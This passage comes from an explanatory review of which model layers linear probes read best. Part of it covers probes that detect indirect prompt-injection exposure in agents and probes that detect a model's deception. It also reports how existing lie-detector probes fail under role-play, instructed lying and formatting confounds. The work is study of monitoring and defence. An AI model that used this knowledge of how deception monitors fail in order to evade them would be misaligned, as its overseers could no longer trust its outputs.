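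The comparison leaves out the layers between the middle and the last. In the hallucination sweep, the best layers for reading Qwen3 before it answered were mostly around two thirds of the way through the model or later. A layer at 70% depth might beat both the middle and the last layer here, but only a full sweep would show that.

Joining all the layers worked best in every model, with an AUROC 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the two single layers. It also makes the probe much larger, with 663,552 weights for Llama 3.3 70B. Sun and colleagues used a strong penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, and 900 examples were enough to train the probe.

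Wu and Wei found that an all-layer probe did worse than a single-layer probe when labels were scarce. With 32 labels on the 72B model, its AUROC was 0.28 lower. It began to do better at about 10,000 labels in the three largest models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. The all-layer probe also scores every token instead of just the last, so reading more layers may not be why it needed so many labels.

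### Exposure to injected instructions

The best layers are much more scattered in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Its probe predicts whether the latest tool result, such as an email or a web page, contains a planted instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeys it.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained probes on eight combinations of a task environment, an attack and a set of instructions for the agent. They tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new, so the scores in the table measure how well a probe transfers to unfamiliar situations.

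| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | 0.979 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | 0.948 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 20 of 24 | 83% | 0.977 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | 0.951 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | 0.976 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% | 0.960 |

None of the eight peaks lies between 50% and 80% of model depth. Kimi K3's best layer may be its last, depending on whether layer numbering starts from 0 or 1.

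All of these are oracle layers, meaning the researchers chose each one by its score on the same test combinations they report. They disclose this, present the figures as a description of where the signal is strongest, and recommend that anyone deploying a probe choose the layer using a separate set of labelled examples.

In some models, finding the exact best layer hardly matters. For Qwen3 8B, probes at layers 12, 18 and 24 had an average AUROC of about 0.97, compared with 0.976 at layer 34. Reading a neighbouring token instead moved the best layer to 24, 31 or 33, with almost the same AUROC. The table lists the best depth as 94%, but AUROC is already nearly as high by a third of the way through the model.

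Qwen3.5 9B is very different. In a comparison of token positions, the best layer at one position near the start of the model's turn was again layer 2, with an AUROC of 0.926, but the average over all layers was 0.718. The same probes averaged 0.982 on their training data. Most layers therefore have some direction that separates the training examples, but in many of them it fails on new attacks and environments, which choosing a layer by its training score would not have revealed.

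Such a sweep shows which layer's probe transfers best, which can differ from the layer where the information is easiest to read in familiar data. A probe might score well on a random split because its layer encodes the wording of particular attacks, then fail when the wording changes. This could partly explain why the peaks here are so far from those for factual truth, although Wu and Wei also tested on kinds of fact absent from training.

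The best layer also changed when the researchers altered the label or the test:

- For Qwen3 8B, the best layer moved from 34 to 11 when the probe had to detect a planted instruction anywhere earlier in the conversation instead of only in the latest tool result.
- For Gemma 4 31B, the original probes did best at layer 7 instead of 53 on attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded.
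- For Qwen3 8B, layers 23 to 26 of 36 did best when a probe trained in English had to work in Chinese and the reverse.

The researchers also probed the base versions of two of the models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The assistant versions had peaked at layers 34 and 2, but both base models peaked at layer 20 (56% and 63% of depth), much closer to the results for factual truth. Assistant training and input format could explain the difference equally well, because the base models read the conversations as plain text, without the special markers that the assistant versions use.

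### Lies and deception

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model is misleading someone, which is different from detecting a false statement. A well-known one for Llama 3.3 70B, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), reads layer 22 of 80, or 28% of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, the best layer for factual truth was 64.

The two probes differ in their model, labels and training text, so the distance between these layers can't be attributed to any one of those differences. The probes may detect different things. Researchers often create examples of deception by instructing a model to lie, and a probe trained on those examples may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

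von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found problems of this kind in earlier work. In some training sets, the instruction to be honest or dishonest was the only difference between the two kinds of example. The researchers tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Some answers came from the ordinary assistant, and others from the same model playing a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Many probes failed to pick out the false answers, especially when the true and false answers followed the same description of the character.

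Three further tests separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will therefore score the wrong answer higher. The other two tests use false answers that are more likely than true ones, and characters who privately believe something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

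This affects the choice of layer as well as the choice of training data. If the honest and dishonest examples can be told apart by an instruction to lie, a sweep finds the layer where that instruction is easiest to read, which need not be the best layer for detecting lies. Validation examples from the same source would not help, because they contain the same clue. It is unknown whether this explains the early layer in Llama 3.3 70B. Repeating the sweep on examples where honest and dishonest answers follow the same instructions would test this explanation.

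### Where to start looking

Layers from the middle to about four fifths of the model's depth are a reasonable first place to look for factual truth, and probably for wrong answers. This range contains all seven of the best layers for truth, most of the medians for hallucination, and the peaks for injected instructions in the two base models. It doesn't contain any of the eight peaks for injected instructions in the assistant models, or the layer that the deception probe reads.

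Reading a layer other than the best one often makes a probe only slightly worse. For Qwen3 8B, reading layer 24 instead of layer 34 lowers AUROC by less than 0.01 in detecting injected instructions. The last layer is also often only slightly worse than an earlier one. The gap is about 0.02 for factual truth in the three largest Qwen2.5 models, and for detecting the need for a tool, the last layer is on average almost as good as the middle layer. But for factual truth in the smallest models the gap is more than 0.08, and in Qwen3.5 9B an average layer scores about 0.2 below the best one at detecting injected instructions. A researcher can't know in advance which of these cases a new model and property will resemble, so even a sweep over a handful of layers is worth running.

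## Sweeps with early peaks or flat curves

The best layer for telling true statements from false ones was past the middle of every model tested. Other properties are easiest to read in the first two layers, or about equally easy at many depths. The clearest cases are properties carried by particular words, such as the gender of the person in a sentence.

### Early peaks for words that name a group

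Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that auditors use to look for social bias. These probes predict which demographic group a sentence mentions. Hai and Li swept every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, two older 12-layer models, for gender, race, religion and age, giving eight combinations of model and attribute. The probes read the average of a sentence's token states.

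The first dataset had 340 pairs of sentences for each attribute. The sentences in each pair differed only in the group, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". AUROC was close to 1 at every depth.

The second dataset was closer to ordinary text, where most sentences do not mention a group. Of its 300 sentences, 90 named a group. The other 210 used neutral words such as "person" and got a random label. Here, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight cases, and the last layer was never best. The best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's, and the difference was larger in BERT than in GPT-2.

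The random labels limit the AUROC a probe can reach. Suppose a probe recognizes both groups perfectly and gives neutral sentences scores in between. It then correctly ranks every positive–negative pair in which at least one sentence names a group, which is 1 − 0.7² = 51% of pairs. It ranks half of the other 49% correctly by chance, so its AUROC is about 0.755. At the middle layer, the actual probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.72.

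The last layer's failure to win any of the eight cases is weak evidence against it. If all 12 layers were equally good and each winner were a random draw, this would happen about half the time. Under the same assumption, the first two layers would between them win five or more cases only about 0.5% of the time. The early peaks are therefore harder to attribute to chance, although the four attributes share sentence templates and are not independent. The gains are oracle gains, and the smallest are well within the noise for 300 sentences.

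### Ceiling effects

The flat curve on matched pairs does not mean that all layers are equally good. It is a ceiling effect: the task is so easy that every layer gets nearly the maximum score. Hai and Li model the two groups as bell-shaped clouds of states whose centres are s standard deviations apart. The best possible AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A separation of 1 gives 0.76, a separation of 2 gives 0.92, and a separation of 4 gives 0.998. Beyond that, the score has almost no room to rise.

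Across six models, the measured separation at the middle layer ranged from about 8 to 40, but AUROC rounded to 1.000 in every case. Two layers could differ just as much in separation and still look identical in a sweep that measures AUROC. AUROC also stayed near its ceiling without the rigid templates. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences, the separation fell by about half or more in the three models they tested, but AUROC never dropped below 0.984.

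Their theory may also explain why the mixed data gave different results. With 30% of sentences naming a group, any separation above 6.6 leads to almost the same limit of 0.755. The early layers therefore probably do better because the right direction is easier to find there with fewer than 90 informative training sentences, not because later layers have lost the information. If so, the curve should flatten as the number of labels grows. Hai and Li measured the separation only at the middle layer, though, so the last layer could be an exception.

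### Why words are easiest to read near the input

In the embedding table, "man" and "woman" each have one fixed vector. If two matched ten-token sentences differ only in that word, the other nine tokens contribute the same amount to both averages, and the whole difference comes from the swapped word. A linear probe only has to find weights that score the two words differently.

As the blocks add context, the vector for "woman" starts to vary from sentence to sentence, and the probe has to find what these versions have in common. That takes more training examples, even if the information is still in the vectors.

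Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found this decline in 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, across six languages. Word identity was prominent in the early layers and weakened with depth, while inflection (grammatical forms such as plural or past tense) remained linearly readable throughout. Inflection is also a property of single words, so not all such properties fade. A plausible reason is that the form of the current word restricts which words can follow it, so a model that predicts the next word can use inflection at every depth.

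*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that parts of speech come first in BERT's layers, followed by sentence structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing). *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn) re-examined this and a similar study and found no conclusive support for such a clean separation by layer.

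### A curve that rises and stays level

In some sweeps, probe performance starts low, rises and does not decline in later layers. Merzouk and colleagues swept the layers of Qwen3-4B with a probe that predicts remaining answer length, using school mathematics problems. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third and levelled off in the upper third.

The number of remaining tokens depends on the whole answer, so the current word alone is a poor guide to it. Accordingly, the probe on the embedding did much worse than a probe that read all layers. Remaining length also concerns the model's own future output, which may be why it stays readable in the last layers. But this is only one sweep on one model and one dataset. Merzouk and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used a nonlinear predictor, found layers 8 to 15 the most informative about length, and they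 think the best location depends on the setup.

### Two properties that both reach 100%

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, compared two kinds of sentiment in Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers. The first task was to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed templates. The probe labelled all 48 test prompts correctly at layer 0, which is the embedding in his numbering. Accuracy stayed at 100% in almost all later layers and fell to 96–98% in the deepest ones.

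In the second task, the adjective could be negated. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. Both classes contain "not" and both kinds of adjective, so no single word indicates the label.

A linear probe on averaged embeddings cannot solve this task. To label the plain sentences correctly, it must score "wonderful" higher than "terrible". Adding "not" changes both sentences in the same way, so the one with "wonderful" still scores higher when it should score lower. The probe can succeed only after the model has combined "not" with the adjective. The table shows the probe's accuracy on 64 test prompts.

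| Layer | Accuracy with negation | Gain over the previous layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 50% | – |
| 1 | 59% | +9 |
| 2 | 64% | +5 |
| 3 | 56% | −8 |
| 4 | 73% | +17 |
| 5 | 88% | +15 |
| 6 | 97% | +9 |
| 7 | 98% | +1 |
| 8 | 100% | +2 |

From layer 8 on, the curve is flat at the ceiling, so the two tasks look almost the same in the upper two thirds of the model, but the probe at layer 0 distinguishes them. For plain sentiment, a score of 100% shows only that the input words already give the answer. For negated sentiment, the model has to process the input further before the same kind of probe can succeed. The dip at layer 3 is probably noise, because accuracies near 60% on 64 prompts have a standard error of about 6 points.

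Adding an embedding probe to a sweep takes almost no extra compute. On Wu and Wei's paired true and false statements, first-layer probes score close to chance, which is the result to hope for. A probe that scores high at layer 0 can still be useful, for example as a filter for abusive words, which may work well on the embedding. But if the aim is to detect something subtler, such as deception, a high score there suggests that the labels correlate with vocabulary.

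### Separate vocabularies and shuffled labels

Separating the vocabulary means testing the probe only on words absent from its training data. This stops it from succeeding by memorizing a list, but words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned "wonderful" can also classify "glorious". Leung used separate adjectives for training and testing, and the probe still scored 100% on plain sentiment at layer 0. When he changed the task to involve negation, the probe could no longer succeed by relying on this similarity.

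Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. The researcher trains a second probe in the same way on randomly reassigned labels, then subtracts its score from the real probe's score to get the real probe's selectivity. Merzouk and colleagues used all layers of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the remaining length of an answer. The average error was 34.5 tokens with the real labels and 67.6 with labels shuffled within each answer, almost as high as the 70.2 from always guessing the median. The shuffled probe could still learn each answer's average remaining length, so most of the real probe's advantage came from tracking position within the answer.

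A single shuffle can mislead on a small dataset. Leung's selectivity for plain sentiment peaked at 0.73 in layer 3. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the shuffled probe must have scored 27% or less on a task where guessing gives 50%. The peak came from an unlucky control rather than a better layer, and averaging over many shuffles would remove it.

Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), use a control that is more directly relevant to early peaks. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. No language model can have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

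Hewitt and Liang applied their control task to ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. The first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than the second on real parts of speech, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. The first layer may have been more accurate because words are easier to recognize there, rather than because it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang consider this explanation possible but not proven.

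The same problem can hide what a model has learned. Accuracy alone didn't show that ELMo had learned anything about parts of speech, because a larger probe reached 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on a baseline of random representations. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher on ELMo, so the probe got much less help from word identity there and must have relied on something else.

### Gains from one layer to the next

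Accuracy at a layer includes everything the layer has inherited from earlier ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore also measure how much each layer adds:

gain(l) = accuracy(l) − accuracy(l−1)

This can miss new information if a layer loses something else at the same time. Their second measure gives the probe both layers at once and compares it with a probe on the earlier layer alone:

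conditional gain(l) = accuracy(l and l−1 together) − accuracy(l−1)

They tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, and trained the probes on 1,000 sentences per language. Two tasks were to predict a word's part of speech, one for words with their most common tag and the other for words with a rarer tag ("run" is usually a verb but sometimes a noun). The other two were to find a word's parent in the sentence's grammatical structure and to find that parent's parent. The table gives averages over the seven models. The last column uses the conditional gain and counts only layers that added something.

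| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of all gains from layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag | 3.6 | 2.3 | 76% |
| Rarer tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Parent's parent | 6.7 | 2.1 | 61% |

For rarer tags, accuracy peaked near the middle of the model, but the largest gain came almost as soon as attention could bring in context. A researcher who looked only at the peak would conclude that the tag information appears roughly five layers later than it does.

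The peaks also varied widely between models with the same architecture. For rarer tags, the best layer was 4 in the Finnish model and 11 in the German one. The models differ in training data as well as language, so this variation can't be attributed to grammar.

Gains are noisier than accuracies because each one is the difference between two measured scores. On a plateau, most gains are noise, and counting only the positive ones makes some of that noise look like contributions from late layers. The true share of the first three layers may therefore be higher than the table shows. Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn that the residual stream can carry information past a layer, so the information seems to disappear and come back. That would make the gains hard to interpret.

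### Choosing a layer from a flat curve or a peak

On a plateau below the ceiling, such as the upper third of Qwen3-4B for remaining length, nearly any layer will do. If a curve is flat at 100%, it is safer to repeat the sweep on harder examples before choosing a layer. Hai and Li's curves were flat on matched pairs, but the gap between the best and last layers reached 0.06 on mixed data.

A peak shows where a particular probe reads a property best, which is all someone building a classifier needs, but it does not show where the model computes the property. Gemma could combine "not" with the adjective in layer 2, in a form a linear probe cannot read, and then only rearrange the result over the next six layers. Leung makes the same distinction and proposes finding the layers responsible with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see how the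 output changes.

A layer that is good for reading is not always good for steering. Li and Subramani found that in some models, the middle layers' activations occupy few dimensions, and that steering worked less well there even though probe accuracy stayed high. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward longer answers. Steering at layer 24 lengthened the answers by about 5% on average, while steering at the same strength at layer 16 made 67% of them reach the 1,024-token limit.

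## Comparisons across model families and training objectives

The best layer to probe for the same property can differ between models. Explaining why requires models that differ in only one respect, such as training objective or number of layers, and few such models exist. In the largest comparison so far, probes work best at very different depths in different model families, but much of this difference may come from how the probe combines a text's tokens.

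### Peak depths in 25 models

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on every layer of 25 models, using 13 English datasets. The tasks were classifying single texts, classifying sentence pairs, rating how similar two sentences are, and answering multiple-choice questions. The study used up to four readouts (rules for turning the token states into one vector) and trained both a linear probe and a small neural network. Each combination of model, dataset, readout and probe gives one curve of score against depth, for 617 curves in total.

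Twelve of the models are encoders such as BERT, which are trained mainly to fill in hidden words (masked language modelling). Two are contrastive sentence encoders, whose training moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Six are encoder-decoders such as T5, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another generates the output. Four are decoder-only models, and one is a small Mamba.

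| Family | Models | Curves | Median best depth | Middle half of best depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 6 | 120 | 17% | 8% to 83% |
| Decoder-only | 4 | 48 | 54% | 33% to 69% |
| State-space (Mamba) | 1 | 8 | 67% | 62% to 71% |
| Masked encoder | 12 | 399 | 73% | 48% to 92% |
| Contrastive sentence encoder | 2 | 42 | 92% | 67% to 100% |

The sentence encoders peak latest, probably because contrastive training compares the last layer's output vectors. Alain and Bengio's image classifiers were also easiest to read at the layer that training acted on directly.

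The 73% for masked encoders may not describe a typical curve. Across all model families, 42% of classification curves peaked in the first third of the model, only 10% in the middle third, and 48% in the last third.

The models are small by current standards, with 66 to 581 million parameters. Each contributes about 25 of the 617 curves, so the curves are far from independent. Differences between families therefore depend on a few models, and the figure for state-space models depends on one.

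### Averaging tokens or reading a summary token

BERT-style models put a special token, usually called CLS, at the start of every text, and researchers often use its state as a summary of the text. Probes on this token peaked in the last third of the model in 66.8% of curves, while probes on the average of all tokens peaked in the first third in 61.1% of curves.

The summary token starts out as the same vector for every text, so a probe on its embedding can do no better than chance. Attention has to bring information about the text into that token, layer by layer. An average of the token vectors includes every word from the start, which may be nearly enough to predict labels that depend on particular words, such as sentiment.

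The two percentages can't be compared fairly, though, because Batra and colleagues averaged tokens only on the classification tasks, where labels often depend on single words. A better comparison uses only the classification results for the 12 masked encoders, where 54 of 96 curves peaked in the first third when the probe read the average, compared with at most 11 of 95 when it read the summary token. The models, datasets and probes are almost exactly the same in both groups, so the readout probably causes most of this shift.

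The readout also affected accuracy more than depth did. On classification, averaging beat the summary token by a mean of 8.3 points when each used its own best layer. The best layer of a masked encoder beat its last layer by a mean of only 3.0 points over all its tasks.

Batra and colleagues report that contrastive sentence models do best at the final layer with a summary-token or last-token readout, but peak early when the probe averages tokens. Of the 12 curves from Sentence-T5 and Instructor, 11 peak early. Both models are built on T5 and count as encoder-decoders in the table above. Based on the published counts, at most 5 of the 12 curves from MPNet and BGE, the two models in the sentence-encoder row, peak early. The early peak may therefore have more to do with T5 than with contrastive training.

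### Encoder-decoders and small decoders

The best depth varied more with the task for encoder-decoders than for other model families. For T5, Flan-T5 and ByT5, which were trained to restore missing stretches of text, all 36 classification curves peaked in the first third of the model, at a median depth of 8%, whether the probe read the average over tokens or the last token. On multiple-choice questions, only half of their curves peaked that early. BART, Sentence-T5 and Instructor typically peaked at around 80% depth on those questions.

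The early peaks on classification may be partly an artefact. The last layer scored suspiciously far below the best one, by 18 to 30 points depending on the readout. The researchers trained every probe with the same learning rate and do not mention standardizing the inputs, so the last layer may have scored badly because of the size of its activations.

The 54% median for decoder-only models is even harder to interpret. Batra and colleagues tested these models only on multiple-choice questions, and half of the 48 curves are labelled as summary-token readouts. GPT-2 and similar models have no summary token, so the probe presumably read the first token. In these models a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the first token's state contains nothing about the rest of the question. These curves are therefore almost flat. The last layer is on average only 0.5 points below the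 best one, and the peak locations are probably noise. Of the 24 curves for last-token readouts, at most 5 peaked in the first third of the layers.

### Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3

Odonnat and colleagues provide better evidence on current decoder-only models, because they used the same 24 tasks, readout and probe for all nine models. Averaged over the tasks, scores peaked at around 70% depth in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. That is about block 25 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and block 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They probed the normalized input to the feedforward network, averaged over tokens, and scores from the residual stream could peak at a different depth.

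| | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best depth | about 70% | near 50% | near 50% |
| Parameters (billions) | 1.7, 4, 8 | 1, 3, 8 | 1, 4, 12 |
| Layers | 28, 36, 36 | 16, 28, 32 | 26, 34, 48 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 36 | up to 9 for the smaller two, about 15 for the largest | 2, 4, 12 |
| Origin of the smaller models | trained from scratch | cut down from the 8B model, then trained to imitate larger ones | trained from scratch |
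| Further training as an assistant | yes | none described | none |

Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B both have 28 layers, so the number of layers can't fully explain the differences between the two families. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same number of parameters and the same vector length, so size can't fully explain them either.

The remaining possible explanations are differences in training data, how the smaller models were made, further training and details of the architecture. Gemma 3, for example, normalizes the outputs of attention and the feedforward network as well as their inputs. The nine models come from only three families, which differ in at least these four ways, so comparing them cannot establish which difference matters.

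Further training would be the easiest explanation to test, because Qwen3 8B also has a base version that could be tested on the same 24 tasks. It may not be the main cause, since Wu and Wei's truth probes still peaked at 64% to 80% of depth in base versions of Qwen2.5. This is weak evidence, though, because they studied a different property with a different readout and an earlier generation of Qwen.

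The gap between families also looks smaller on other tasks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model at ten relative depths on three concepts: truthfulness, sentiment and a label on PopQA, a collection of factual questions. On average, the best layer was 14 of 32 in LLaMA (44%), 18 of 32 in Qwen (56%) and 24 of 48 in Gemma (50%).

Qwen again peaked deepest, but this matters little because AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any model and concept from three eighths of the way through the model onward. Qwen's best layer beat the one the study originally used by about 0.003, while the 95% confidence interval around a single score in the LLaMA results extends about 0.008 to either side.

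*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a mathematics problem can be solved. The probes typically peaked at layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and layer 18 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. If these models have 32 and 36 layers, as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B do, both peaks are at the same relative depth, 50%.

The best layer to probe can also differ much more than this between models. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) covers three omni-modal models, which handle several kinds of input such as text, images and sound. The best layer to probe was at 29% of depth in MiniCPM and at 81% and 100% in the other two. The best layer for steering varied less, falling between 48% and 74% in all three.

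### Model size within a family

The Pythia models are well suited to isolating the effect of size because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the best depth for a hallucination probe in four of them. The best depth was 45% of the way through the network at 160 million parameters, 0% (the embedding) at 410 million, 47% at 1.4 billion and 25% at 6.9 billion.

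The paper describes the best depth as varying systematically with scale, but these four figures show no such trend, even without the 0%, which the paper warns may come from a fault in the extraction code. In the study's other six models, the best depth ranged from 9% in GPT-2 Small to 85% in Qwen2.5 7B. The paper links Qwen's late peak to instruction tuning, but the models also differ in data and architecture.

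An older study, *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion about size. It probed nine Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen models on nine datasets covering facts, emotion and reasoning. Within a family, probe accuracy usually levelled off at a smaller relative depth in larger models, with exceptions such as a coin-flip task in the Qwen models. At about 7 billion parameters, the three families had similar peak accuracies but levelled off at different depths.

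Jin and colleagues' finding about model size is weak evidence on where to put a probe. The layer where accuracy starts to plateau is not necessarily the layer where it is highest, and it is unclear how they located the start. They define the "converging point" as the deepest layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the previous layer's. On a plateau, that is the last layer, so the early converging points they report must come from some other rule.

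### Entropy across depth in BERT, Pythia and Mamba

Skean and colleagues also compared families without using labels. They ran the WikiText collection of Wikipedia articles through BERT-base, Pythia 410M and Mamba 370M and measured how the states change with depth. Their main measure is the entropy of the token states within one text. If Z is a matrix with one row per token and λ(i) are the eigenvalues of Z·Zᵀ, then

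p(i) = λ(i) / (sum of all λ)

entropy = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

Entropy is high when the token states spread over many directions. With four equally important directions, each p is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If one direction has a p of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17. The researchers also measured curvature, the average angle by which the path through successive token states turns. Another measure was how much a text's vector changes after small edits such as swapped letters.

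Entropy stayed high throughout BERT's layers but dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, and the drop was deeper in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to Pythia's training objective, next-token prediction, which they argue makes the model discard details in the middle layers and keep the information that many tasks need.

Mamba also learns by next-token prediction, but the paper's text describes its curves as flatter than Pythia's. A figure caption instead groups the two models together as changing strongly. If the text is right, next-token prediction alone does not produce the dip, and attention may play a part.

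One possible cause of the entropy collapse is the unusually long first-token vector that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in the middle layers of many transformers. A vector that long would account for almost all of the sum of the eigenvalues, so entropy would collapse even if the other states stayed as varied as before.

A middle layer can outperform the last layer even without a dip in entropy. BERT's entropy did not dip, but one of its middle layers still beat its last layer on the 32 English tasks. The direction of attention also does not by itself determine how high entropy is. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions that other researchers had converted to read text in both directions. The version trained without labels had higher entropy than the original, and the version with additional supervised training had lower entropy.

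### Image models and the role of autoregression

Image models make it easier to compare training objectives, because researchers have trained similar transformers in many different ways. Skean and colleagues probed five of these models on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ViT learned from labels, BEiT and MAE from reconstructing hidden patches of an image, and DINOv2 from matching altered views of the same image. Accuracy rose through to the final layers in these four. The fifth, AIM, is autoregressive, meaning it learned by predicting each patch from the previous ones. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in language models. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes the middle peak in both text and images.

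Later results contradict the stronger claim that only autoregressive models have better middle layers. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces image models from Meta that were trained contrastively on images and text. Their best embeddings for a wide range of tasks were in the intermediate layers.

Odonnat and colleagues then tested 15 image models on 18 datasets. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings, middle layers clearly beat the last one in all four model families, three of which (ViT, DINOv2 and DINOv3) are not autoregressive. Among models with 307 million parameters, choosing the best layer and position within a block gave an average gain of 4.4 points for ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.7 for DINOv3 and 1.8 for AIMv2, which is autoregressive. If autoregression were the main cause of these gains, AIMv2 should have gained the most.

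AIMv2 is an imperfect test because a separate decoder predicts the image patches and text. The probes read only the image encoder, whose last layer, unlike a language model's, isn't used directly to make the predictions.

Another explanation is distribution shift, a mismatch between the images a model was trained on and those the probe classifies. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), an earlier study of a single ViT with 86 million parameters, calls this the primary cause of the drop in deeper layers. The code for both studies comes from Odonnat's account, so they are not independent. But two experiments by Odonnat and colleagues make the explanation more convincing because they change the data or the training while keeping the architecture fixed.

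In one experiment, probes trained on ordinary small photographs were tested on copies with increasing blur, noise and other damage. As the damage grew, the best layer to probe moved earlier on average across the 15 models. The models and labels stayed the same, so the best layer can move without changing the training objective or architecture.

In the second, they probed the ViT before and after fine-tuning the whole network on four datasets. Before fine-tuning, the middle layers did best on the datasets that differed most from the pretraining images. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layers on all four. This is the clearest evidence that training changes which layer is best to probe, and it is consistent with the idea that the last layer is best for the labels a network was trained to predict.

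Distribution shift may also explain much of the disagreement. ImageNet-1k is part of the larger collection on which ViT models commonly train, so it involves almost no shift for them and should produce a rising curve. Quickdraw is a much harder test. AIM's middle peak on ImageNet-1k still suggests that autoregressive training can produce such a peak without a large shift, though AIM is only one model. Autoregressive training is therefore probably one cause of better middle layers, but they also occur without it.

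### Transferring a depth to another model

For a current decoder-only model and a label that describes a whole text, 50% to 70% of depth is a reasonable range to try first. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layers for probing the normalized feedforward input stayed in this range across model sizes. Probing that input at 60% depth in every model scored 0 to 0.7 points below each model's own best location, with an average gap of 0.4 points. These results include the Qwen3 models, which peak closer to 70%. The figures somewhat favour the 60% rule, because the researchers derived it from the same nine models and scores.

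The range should be wider for other properties and readouts. Truth probes on Qwen2.5 peaked as late as 80% of the model's depth, so the search range for similar properties should extend at least that far. The range should include the first few layers for a BERT-style model with averaged tokens. Mrykhin and Malykh prefer to count layers back from the end, which could suit some hallucination probes better than a percentage of depth.

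A layer number transfers much less well than a relative depth, even within a family. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama 3.1 8B but is the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The range from 50% to 70% of depth is roughly layers 16 to 22 in a 32-layer model and 40 to 56 in an 80-layer one. Testing every second or fourth layer in that range, plus a few outside it, would show whether a new model follows the same pattern.

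## Why late layers turn toward next-token prediction

A decoder-only language model uses the state after the last block only to compute scores for the next token. States in the middle of the network also supply information to later tokens. This difference is the leading explanation for why probes for properties such as truth or sentiment often do better on middle layers. There is good evidence that late layers turn toward prediction, but less direct evidence that this lowers probe accuracy.

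### What uses each layer's output

In a 32-block model, the blocks after block 16 keep updating the state at each token position, and attention at later positions can copy information out of it. What block 16 adds to the residual stream is available to attention in all 16 later blocks, while what block 31 adds is available only in block 32. The output of block 32 goes straight to the final normalization and the unembedding, so no attention step uses it.

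This affects what the model learns to store at each depth. During training, the error on a text of T tokens is a sum with one term per position:

total loss = loss(1) + loss(2) + … + loss(T)

where loss(t) measures how badly the model predicted the token after position t. Changing a middle-layer state at position t can affect loss(t) and every later term. Training can therefore favour storing something there that only helps fifty tokens later, such as the subject of an article. Changing the last state at position t affects loss(t) and nothing else.

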